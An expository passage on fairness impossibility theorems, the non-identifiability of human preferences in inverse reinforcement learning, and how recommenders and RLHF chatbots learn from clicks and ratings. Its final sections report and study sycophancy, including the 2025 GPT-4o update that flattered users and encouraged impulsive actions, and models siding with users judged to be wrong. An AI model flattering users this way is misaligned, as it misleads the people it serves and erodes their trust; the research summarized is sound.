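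The reversal is harder to explain. The city admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgments, and the model may have learned patterns that held among past investigations but not among new applicants. Chance may also have played some part, given the size of the pilot. The impossibility theorem doesn't explain the reversal, because it doesn't predict which group will come off worse and doesn't rule out the single kind of equality that the city wanted. Amsterdam met the theorem's premises, and the growing gap in FDR was the sort of drawback that the theorem leads one to expect, but the city dropped Smart Check for other reasons.

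### An equation for the total

The theorem shows that some unfairness must remain, but designers also need to know how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) give an exact answer in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* for probability scores that are calibrated overall, meaning that the outcome occurs at the stated rate when all groups are pooled.

They measure two kinds of unfairness. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score. They take a weighted sum of each, with weights that are largest where many people are and where the two groups are evenly mixed. Call the sums B and C. Then

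B + C = MSE × D.

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0). D is one group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. D is zero when the base rates are equal.

The proof starts from the covariance between outcome and group, which measures how strongly they go together. This covariance equals V × D, where V is the variance of the outcome. Elzayn and Goldin split it by score. The part within each score adds up to C, and because the score is calibrated overall, the remainder is the covariance between score and group. They then split that remainder by outcome. The part within each outcome adds up to B, and the rest is V × D × s, where s is the average score of people with the outcome minus the average score of people without it. Therefore B + C = V × (1 − s) × D. For a calibrated score, V × (1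 − s) equals the MSE.

The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues follows. If every gap is zero, B + C is zero, so either the score is never wrong or the base rates are equal.

In ProPublica's original counts, Black defendants made up 66 percent of the people with a new arrest and 55 percent of those without one, so D is about 0.12. Suppose a score has an MSE of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for giving everyone the overall base rate. B + C is then about 0.024. If the score is calibrated within each group, C is zero, so the imbalance term B is about 0.024. Dividing by the weights, which add up to 0.236, gives an average gap of about 0.10, meaning that Black defendants would on average score about ten percentage points higher than white defendants with the same outcome.

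This gap is large. A score based on race alone has a gap of 0.12, the difference between the two base rates. Reducing the gap to 0.05 while keeping the score calibrated would require an MSE of about 0.10, less than half of 0.21.

Elzayn and Goldin also derive a version for yes-or-no flags, which applies directly to COMPAS's flags. The total on the same counts is 0.026. About 56 percent of it comes from unequal error rates, and the other 44 percent comes from unequal rearrest rates among people with the same flag. Two-thirds of the second part comes from people COMPAS did not flag, whose rearrest rates predictive parity does not measure.

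When Elzayn and Goldin trained models on COMPAS and three other data sets, adding features made the models more accurate and reduced total unfairness, and the results closely followed the equation. When they applied standard methods for making models fairer, the methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. These methods also tended to make the models less accurate, which increased total unfairness.

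The equation can understate unfairness because gaps in opposite directions cancel. A score that is too high for one group's reoffenders and too low for its non-reoffenders can have a small B and still be unfair to many people. So the total is better read as a minimum, because the absolute values of the gaps can add up to more than MSE × D but never less.

The link between unfairness and accuracy also requires a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a model predicts an amount between 0 and 1, and its only input is whether the amount is above one half. It predicts 0.75 if so and 0.25 if not. Suppose also that 90 percent of the people above one half and 10 percent of those below it belong to one group, but that group membership gives no further information about the amount. The prediction is then calibrated within both groups and perfectly balanced, even though the groups have different averages and the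 model makes errors.

### Approximate fairness

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners are usually content if the gaps between groups are small rather than exactly zero, and that this is often possible. They used five real data sets on subjects such as exam results, loans and diabetes. For 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute, they searched for a set of people whose selection would give nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs across groups. They found one in all but three cases.

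Because the search used the true outcomes, it shows that a suitable selection exists, but not that a model could find it from the information available beforehand. Bell and colleagues leave that as an open problem. In their wider analysis, they report that a margin of five percentage points is often enough when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by up to 20. Base rates near 50 percent help, as does selecting few people. In the diabetes data, where the base rates of men and women differ by 45 points, solutions existed only when the selection covered 5 to 10 percent of patients.

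COMPAS itself can meet a five-point margin on all three measures if a court randomly ignores 44 percent of the flags on Black defendants and 14 percent of the flags on white defendants. In ProPublica's counts, the expected false positive rates become 25 percent for Black defendants and 20 percent for white defendants, the false negative rates become 60 and 55 percent, and the PPVs stay at 63 and 59 percent.

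But the tool now misses 60 percent of Black reoffenders, up from 28 percent. Among people without a flag, 46 percent of Black defendants and 31 percent of white defendants have a new arrest, so the gap has grown from 6 points to 15. The total in Elzayn and Goldin's equation has risen slightly, from 0.026 to 0.028, and nearly all of it now comes from the unequal meaning of the flags for the two groups. The same shift happens whenever a tool flags few people, because the people without a flag then have roughly their group's base rate, and the difference in base rates reappears among them.

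Bell and colleagues are right that the theorem does not rule out near-equality on the three usual measures. That matters if a five-point margin is good enough and the fourth measure can be ignored. But their result doesn't make the conflict small, because the equation fixes the total for a given level of accuracy.

### Giving up one criterion, or separating score from decision

Another way to weaken the goal is to keep calibration within groups and require only one other kind of equality. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues proved in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that this is sometimes possible, but it has an unattractive consequence. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues implies that, if a group's scores stay calibrated, the average score of its non-reoffenders can rise only if the average score of its reoffenders falls. Equalizing one kind of error therefore means making the scores worse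 for the group that has less of it. The method picks some members of that group at random and gives them the group's base rate instead of their own score. Pleiss and colleagues showed that, if the original scores cannot be improved, no other method achieves the same equality with fewer errors.

Even this was impossible in their test on COMPAS. The least informative calibrated score for white defendants gives everyone the white base rate of reoffending, so the average score of white non-reoffenders can't exceed that rate, and the average for Black non-reoffenders was already higher. In a test on income data, the method equalized the false negative rates of men and women but widened the gap in their false positive rates.

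Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, keep both calibration and equal error rates. They require calibration for the score within each group, and equal error rates for the decisions made by applying a single cut-off to that score. They prove that decisions can come from some calibrated score with cut-off c whenever, in each group, the outcome occurs among at least a share c of the people flagged and less than a share c of the others. These shares can differ between groups.

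For example, suppose a tool flags 60 percent of reoffenders and 30 percent of non-reoffenders in both groups, with ProPublica's base rates. Among those flagged, 68 percent of Black defendants and 56 percent of white defendants reoffend. Among those not flagged, 38 percent of Black defendants and 27 percent of white defendants do. If each person's score is the reoffense rate for their race and flag status, the scores are calibrated, and a cut-off of 0.54 reproduces the flags, so the error rates are equal. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar used this same cut-off on the real COMPAS scores and removed the disparity in error rates while preserving calibration.

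This doesn't contradict either theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues required balance in the scores themselves, but here reoffenders' scores average 0.56 in one group and 0.45 in the other. Chouldechova required equal PPVs, and Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that these must differ. Their method also has to blur or randomize some of the original scores, so it may put two people with the same original risk on different sides of the cut-off because of their race, which is the treatment Long objected to.

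The separation is useful to someone who wants a score that means the same in every group and decisions with equal error rates, since the theorems don't rule out having both. It would not have satisfied Northpointe, because the PPVs in the example are 12 points apart, while those of the COMPAS flags the company defended were 4 points apart.

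## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what an agent values

The fairness theorems limit what a tool can do when everyone knows the outcomes. Other theorems show that there are limits to how much an observer can learn about someone's goals from their behavior, because different goals can produce the same behavior. This problem is called non-identifiability.

This matters to engineers because many tasks have no obvious reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action to represent what an agent wants. In chess, the reward can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but nobody has a similar formula for driving well. **Inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain examples of behaviour. That function can also guide a machine in situations the examples don't cover, where simply copying the behaviour may not work.

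Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can work well in practice. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say they believe this is the largest published application of IRL. Any reward function that ranks the available routes correctly is enough for recommending routes, even if it isn't the true one.

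### Ambiguity when the agent is perfectly rational

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) introduced the problem and showed which reward functions fit a given behavior, assuming that the agent behaves optimally. Suppose an agent moves between states and receives reward R(s) in state s. A reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. The agent follows a policy π, which gives an action for every state. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving between states under π, and P_a the same table for an agent that always takes action a.

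The long-run values of the states, V, satisfy V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no action leads, on average, to more valuable states than the policy's own choice does:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Observing an agent's optimal policy π gives a list of inequalities that its reward function R must satisfy, but usually many reward functions satisfy them. R = 0 always does, because every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero.

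Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which behaviour is optimal. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) express the same preferences in different units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperatures.

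Ambiguity also arises when the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, though less, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Moving the walls so that y is close and x is far away can show which is true.

An experimenter who can design environments freely can provably remove this kind of ambiguity about an agent's rewards. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent shows where the state's reward lies between the two extremes. One experiment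 can test many states at once, so about 30 experiments are enough to find the rewards of 1,000 states to within a thousandth of the range.

Few experimenters have that much control, and behaviour in a single environment can reveal very little about an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh simulated an agent on a grid of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With only one maze to learn from, even the best method they tried produced reward estimates whose largest error averaged more than 5.

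### When the agent may make mistakes

People don't behave optimally, and their mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this creates an ambiguity that no collection of environments can resolve. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which maps the reward function to behavior, including all mistakes and biases. The person's policy is π = p(R). An observer sees only π, so there are two unknowns and one known quantity, as in x + y = 10.

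For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observations would add nothing.

For example, suppose a waiter offers tea or coffee to three people, and all of them always take tea.

| | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
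|---|---|---|---|
| Rational person | 1 | −1 | Takes the drink with the higher reward |
| Perverse person | −1 | 1 | Takes the drink with the lower reward |
| Indifferent person | 0 | 0 | Takes tea regardless of reward |

Suppose a rational person, a perverse person who orders what they like least, and an indifferent person all order tea. To please them, the waiter should bring the rational person tea, the perverse person coffee, and the indifferent person either. A longer menu wouldn't help the waiter tell them apart. If the perverse person's rewards are the exact reverse of the rational person's, the two will order the same drink from every menu, and the indifferent person may be following a fixed list. Gambles don't help either. Amin and Singh's procedure would reconstruct the perverse person's reward function in reverse.

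Regret measures the effect of this ignorance as the reward lost compared with the best possible policy. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2, when the waiter brings a drink worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If the waiter brings tea with probability q, the expected regret is 2(1 − q) when the person wants tea and 2q when the person wants coffee. One of these is always at least 1, so no policy can guarantee an expected regret below 1, half the worst possible.

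Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. It can be derived by comparing a reward function R, for which the worst possible regret can occur, with its negative, −R. For any policy, the regrets under R and −R add up to the difference in value between the best and worst policies for R, which is the worst possible regret. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half that amount or more. The observed behaviour can't rule out either R or −R, because every reward function fits it under some planner.

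This is a worst-case result. A waiter who assumes that perverse customers are rare will bring tea, and will usually be right if they are rare. But watching customers order can't show that they are.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue that the simplest pair that fits the behaviour need not be a sensible one.

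Suppose we have the shortest program for a planner and reward function that together fit a person's behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, and a few more operations turn the behaviour into a degenerate pair, which fits perfectly but gives no useful information. One such pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores rewards and reproduces the behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward. Under this pair, the person has never made a mistake. These pairs take only a few extra operations to build, so they are almost as simple as the simplest pair.

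Reversing a sensible pair of planner p and reward function R also adds almost no complexity. The planner −p flips the sign of every reward and then applies p, so −p given −R produces the same behaviour as p given R. A program that minimizes reward is about as long as one that maximizes it. If we prefer the simplest pair, a difference of a few symbols would therefore decide between a person's values and their exact opposite, and it could favour either.

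This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-symbol name for the sensible pair, that pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations above can be written as short programs, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

They also conjecture, but do not prove, that any sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. We can't tell from a record of those payments how much of each one was a mistake.

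A sensible pair might be complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behavior. If brains work by pursuing goals in a flawed way, the degenerate pairs would have to be built from the sensible one, which would make them slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments don't rule this out. But even then, the reversed pair would be about as simple as the sensible one.

Simplicity works well in physics, where theories also have parts that can be traded off against each other. But physicists mainly want predictions, and this ambiguity is harmless when predicting a person, since every pair that fits the whole policy makes the same predictions. Armstrong stresses in *Preferences as an Instinctive Stance* that we look for someone's preferences in order to satisfy them, and for that purpose it matters a great deal which pair is correct.

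### Normative assumptions

A **normative assumption** is an assumption about someone's reward function or planner that observations cannot establish, but that lets an observer choose among the pairs of reward function and planner that fit the person's behaviour. One example is "people usually choose what they prefer", which a recommender system relies on when it treats a click as a sign of liking.

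The most common such assumption in IRL is noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always. For tea and coffee, the model is

ln(P(tea)/P(coffee)) = β × (R(tea) − R(coffee)),

where P is the probability of each choice and β measures how rational the person is. If someone takes tea nine times out of ten, the left side is about 2.2. The data determine only the product on the right. Tea may be better by 2.2 with β = 1, or worse by 2.2 with β = −1.

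It seems safe to assume that β is positive, but riskier to assume that all mistakes are random. If someone wants to quit smoking but gives in every evening, a model that assumes random mistakes will infer that the person wants to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann note that methods that assume noisy rationality give wrong results when mistakes are repeated.

The paper's first theorem shows that machines need at least one assumption that doesn't come from watching behavior to learn what people value, not that they can't learn it. The paper calls the proof trivial, and a critic might dismiss the theorem as trivial too, since nobody believes that people have planners that ignore their rewards. But anyone who excludes such planners has to decide which planners are believable, and behavior alone doesn't settle that.

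One objection is that people often agree about each other's mistakes. When a chess player blunders and loses, spectators don't conclude that the player wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. If so, designers may be able to build those assumptions into a machine.

It's unclear how widely people agree on how to explain behaviour or judge whether it is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Where people disagree, a designer would have to decide whose judgment to build in.

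### Evidence other than choices

An observer could also ask people what they want. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of when this would help. Suppose two worlds produce exactly the same records of someone's life but call for different actions. Any procedure that uses only the records gives the same answers with the same probabilities in both worlds. The probabilities of the two correct answers can't add up to more than one, so the procedure is wrong at least half the time in at least one world. More records of the same kind don't change this, but a reliable statement of preference can.

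It is hard to know which statements are reliable, because speaking is also behaviour, and the perverse tea drinker might answer "tea" when asked. To learn from the answer, a listener has to assume that people mostly know what they want and report it honestly. That is often more plausible than assuming that people always choose what they want, but it isn't always true. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that what people say about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

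The theorem covers only what people do, so it does not rule out learning their values from evidence about how their brains produce that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been playing confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. Perhaps she wants money and, judging by the cards, expects to win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and, judging by his confidence, expects to lose. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see how she estimates her chance of winning and whether she calls when it is high or low.

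Even then, we would need to know which part of the program represents the chance of winning. A programmer may have labeled that part, but brains have no such labels. The researcher Steven Byrnes once asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a further function that turns the model into beliefs, preferences and biases. Such a function would contain normative assumptions, though knowledge of the brain might make some of them much easier to defend.

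Evolutionary history might help in a similar way. Some apparent biases may have been efficient ways to pursue goals in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that inferring preferences from this history assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they consider certainly false. People who use contraception are a counterexample.

### The same problem in economics

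Economists independently encountered a closely related problem. In the 1980s, John Rust helped develop dynamic discrete choice, a method for inferring people's preferences from their choices over time. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high. The economists estimated car owners' preferences and used them to predict the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

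In Rust's model, the reward for an action a in state s is r(s, a) plus a random amount that the person knows and the economist doesn't. With a standard assumption about the random part, this gives the same formula for choice probabilities as the noisy rationality used in IRL, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also explains. Rearranging Rawat and Rust's equations shows exactly how much remains unknown:

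r(s, a) = σ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a)V(s′).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in state s, σ is the scale of the random part, p is the probability of each next state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and V(s) is the long-run value of state s. Even an economist who knows π, p, σ and γ cannot observe V. Any values of V give a reward function that exactly reproduces the observed choices. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 rewards to find, but the choices determine only 400 independent numbers.

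Economists resolve this ambiguity with a normalization. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), for example, describes setting the reward of a reference action, such as an outside option, to zero in every state. Some conclusions don't depend on the normalization. The best plan stays the same as long as the environment and the discounting do, because the terms containing V cancel when we add up discounted rewards over time.

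A normalization doesn't settle whether people make mistakes. In Rust's model, people act optimally, so anyone who makes an odd choice must have had a private reason for it. IRL researchers often use the same formula to describe people who make random errors. The choices fit both interpretations equally well, which is the same ambiguity between planner and reward. This has little effect on predictions of how many cars Danes will buy. But it matters for the study's conclusion that lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on gasoline would make most Danes better off, which depends on assuming that they choose cars in their own interest.

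### Impatience and preferences

V no longer cancels when someone plans on a person's behalf with a different discount from the one that person used. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied this problem because people don't seem to discount the future at a constant rate. Exponential discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of γ^t. Hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behavior better, gives it a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant. A hyperbolic discounter can make a plan and later abandon it even if nothing unexpected happens.

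In Skalse and Abate's example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step after that has a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance, so it beats going home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Someone who doesn't foresee this change buys the membership and never uses it.

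Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment of this kind, the person's behavior also fits other reward functions that would call for a different plan under exponential discounting. This holds even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts and chooses, unless the person's discounting gives the next step the same weight as exponential discounting does.

Suppose Anna and Ben discount in the same way. Anna has the rewards above. Ben likes owning a membership, so he gets a reward of 1 from that, −2 from exercising and 2 from the benefits of exercise. At the gym, exercising is worth −2 + 2/2 = −1 to Ben, the same as to Anna. Buying the membership is worth 1 to each of them in advance, in Ben's case because he plans to go home afterwards. So they behave identically, and a model of noisy choice would also predict the same frequency of mistakes for both.

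Suppose an adviser wants to help them act more patiently and discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 27 = 11 to Anna but −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 to Ben. The adviser should encourage Anna to exercise and leave Ben alone, but can't tell them apart by their behavior.

Unlike the tea drinkers, Anna and Ben would behave differently from each other in another environment. If the gym sold a membership card that didn't let anyone in, Ben would buy it and Anna wouldn't. An adviser can't learn this from records of ordinary memberships alone, however many there are.

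## Recommenders and assistants that learned from clicks and ratings

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can infer what people value from their behavior only if we also assume something about their mistakes. Companies that rank posts or train chatbots usually assume that people click on what they want and give high ratings to what serves them well. Both assumptions have failed in widely used products. It is less clear whether the ambiguity between values and mistakes caused those failures, because the companies could often have collected better data and sometimes overruled warnings.

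### Impulsive and reflective users

Most social media platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of behavior, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) asked what happens when a platform's operators want to make users happy but can observe only their behavior. They compare the platform to a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

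In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and the user then continues without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Every item also takes time that the user could have spent on something worth W. On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items and the impulsive self adds p/(1 − p) more, so

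session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose two video apps both have v = 4 and W = 1. On the first, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, so users want five videos and watch one more than they wanted. On the second, q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, so users want two and watch four more. Sessions last six videos on average in both apps, but a session is worth 14 to a user of the first and only 2 to a user of the second. Swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so no one could tell the apps apart from session lengths alone, even with unlimited data.

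Maximizing engagement can then do harm. If the second app makes its videos more tempting without making them more valuable, sessions grow until they last eight videos, at which point using the app is worth nothing to the user. Any further increase makes the user quit. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

A company could also learn something from who comes back. If a user's alternatives were worth 2 per video instead of 1, the first app would still be worth opening and the second would not. But this works only if the reflective self decides whether to open the app, which is an assumption about how people make mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones.

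### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each person, and also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

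Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger. Across all tweets, the algorithm's selection made participants feel worse about their political opponents. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement algorithm than with tweets in chronological order.

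The differences are small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. For most tweets, engagement was a fair guide to what people said they wanted. But the audit shows that engagement and stated preferences can point in opposite directions on one kind of content, and it controls for the possibility that people just follow angry accounts.

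Comparing what Twitter users engage with to what they say they want can't show which preference is the real one. Someone who replies to angry tweets but asks for fewer of them may be struggling with an impulse, or may be giving the respectable answer to a survey. The comparison also doesn't show that Twitter misunderstood its users, because a company that earns money from attention may rank by engagement even if it knows that users would prefer something else.

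### Learning from ratings

Chatbot developers rely on a similar assumption. In **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices by scoring each answer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

The usual assumption is noisy rationality, the model from the tea and coffee example. Here people choose between two answers instead of two drinks, and β again measures how consistently they choose the better option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains that developers normally use one fixed β for all the feedback.

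Suppose a user states a false belief. Answer A agrees, answer B corrects it, and 60 percent of raters choose A. With β = 1, the reward model scores A about 0.4 higher than B, since ln(60/40) is about 0.4. Raters may think that agreement makes A better by 0.4, or A may be worse by 0.6 while a bias toward agreement adds 1.0. The comparisons can't distinguish these cases because they determine only the sum of the quality difference and the bias.

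Researchers could measure how much flattery raises an answer's rating by showing raters two answers that differ only in whether they flatter the user. But they could not tell from the result whether the higher rating reflects something people value or a mistake they make. The same goes for length and confidence. If raters choose the longer or more confident of two equally good answers, the reward model will learn to favor length or confidence.

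Economists draw a similar conclusion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the learned reward is only partially identified, because comparisons reveal differences in reward only for the kinds of answers raters saw. It adds that a reward learned from such preferences does not measure people's welfare unless there is an independent reason to interpret it that way.

Pooling many raters creates a different problem, in which no reward function fits. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Adding more raters of the same kinds would not remove this cycle. No three rewards can reproduce it, and the noisy-choice model fits it best by giving all three answers the same reward. Dong and Yu (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability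 Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, trace this impossibility to classical voting theory.

### From a small bias to a flattering chatbot

Training can turn a small bias in ratings into a large change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyzed this effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the standard formulation, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(kr) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where r is the answer's learned reward and k is how strongly training favors high reward.

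Suppose the reward difference is 0.4, as in the example above, and the chatbot agrees with the false belief 30 percent of the time before this training. If all agreeing answers have the same reward and all corrections have the same lower reward, the chatbot will agree 39 percent of the time when k = 1 and 76 percent when k = 5. At k = 5 it is more biased than the raters, only 60 percent of whom preferred agreement. If the chatbot had never agreed with the false belief before training, it would still never agree afterward. Shapira and colleagues report that such gaps in reward were common in their experiments and shifted behavior in every configuration they considered.

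OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. By the company's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it.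 OpenAI released it because of those positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

The only evidence for the cause is OpenAI's own account, and the company did not report an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from the other changes. Independent work confirms that people can like sycophantic answers that serve them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic one left people 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

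The same researchers tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum. In each case, readers had judged that the person asking for advice was in the wrong. On average, the models said that the person was not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

### When the model of the person is wrong

If noisy rationality describes people poorly, one might try to learn their biases from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained an adjustable planner to match how a person chooses actions. In some cases, this recovered the person's rewards better than a wrong assumption about their biases did. But the adjustable planner was approximate, and using it in place of an exact planner reduced accuracy far more than learning the biases improved it. As a compromise, they recommended combining learning with what psychologists already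 know about human biases.

A bias can even help an observer who knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer where that reward is. An observer who thought the optimist was rational would draw the wrong conclusion from the same steps.

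Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a very small bias in the model of a person, if it is of the worst possible kind, can make the inferred reward wrong by any amount. The noisy-choice formula shows how this can happen. If a person chooses A over B 99 percent of the time, the inferred difference in reward is 4.6. At 99.99 percent, less than one percentage point higher, it is 9.2. The inferred difference grows without limit as the frequency approaches 100 percent.

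This is a worst case. Hong and colleagues also proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. A more accurate model of people should then lead to better estimates of what they want. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the observer has to get the better model from something other than the behavior it is interpreting.

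More recent work has adapted these ideas to chatbots. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes adjusting β to counter raters' biases instead of keeping it fixed, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each rater a separate β. A single positive β can't correct a shared preference for flattery, because the flattering answer would still get the higher reward, so someone has to decide which choices to trust less.

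A rater's choice also depends on what the rater believes the machine can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a choice between a short path and a longer one. Preferring the short path makes sense if the trained machine will follow it perfectly, but can lead to worse results if the machine will make mistakes. A study with human participants confirmed that such beliefs affect the preferences people give. Whether two raters agree therefore doesn't reliably show whether they want the same thing.

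### Bad data or missing information?

Clicks and quick ratings may be only convenient substitutes for what companies should measure, in which case better data would fix the problem. The evidence partly supports this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a set from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 points in votes by users of a public website, and only 1.5 points in a set that developers had designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

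The contrast was sharper when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. The website's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the raters in the five-country set slightly favored the less agreeable one. How developers collect ratings may therefore matter a great deal, but the three sets contain different questions and answers, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the raters or their instructions.

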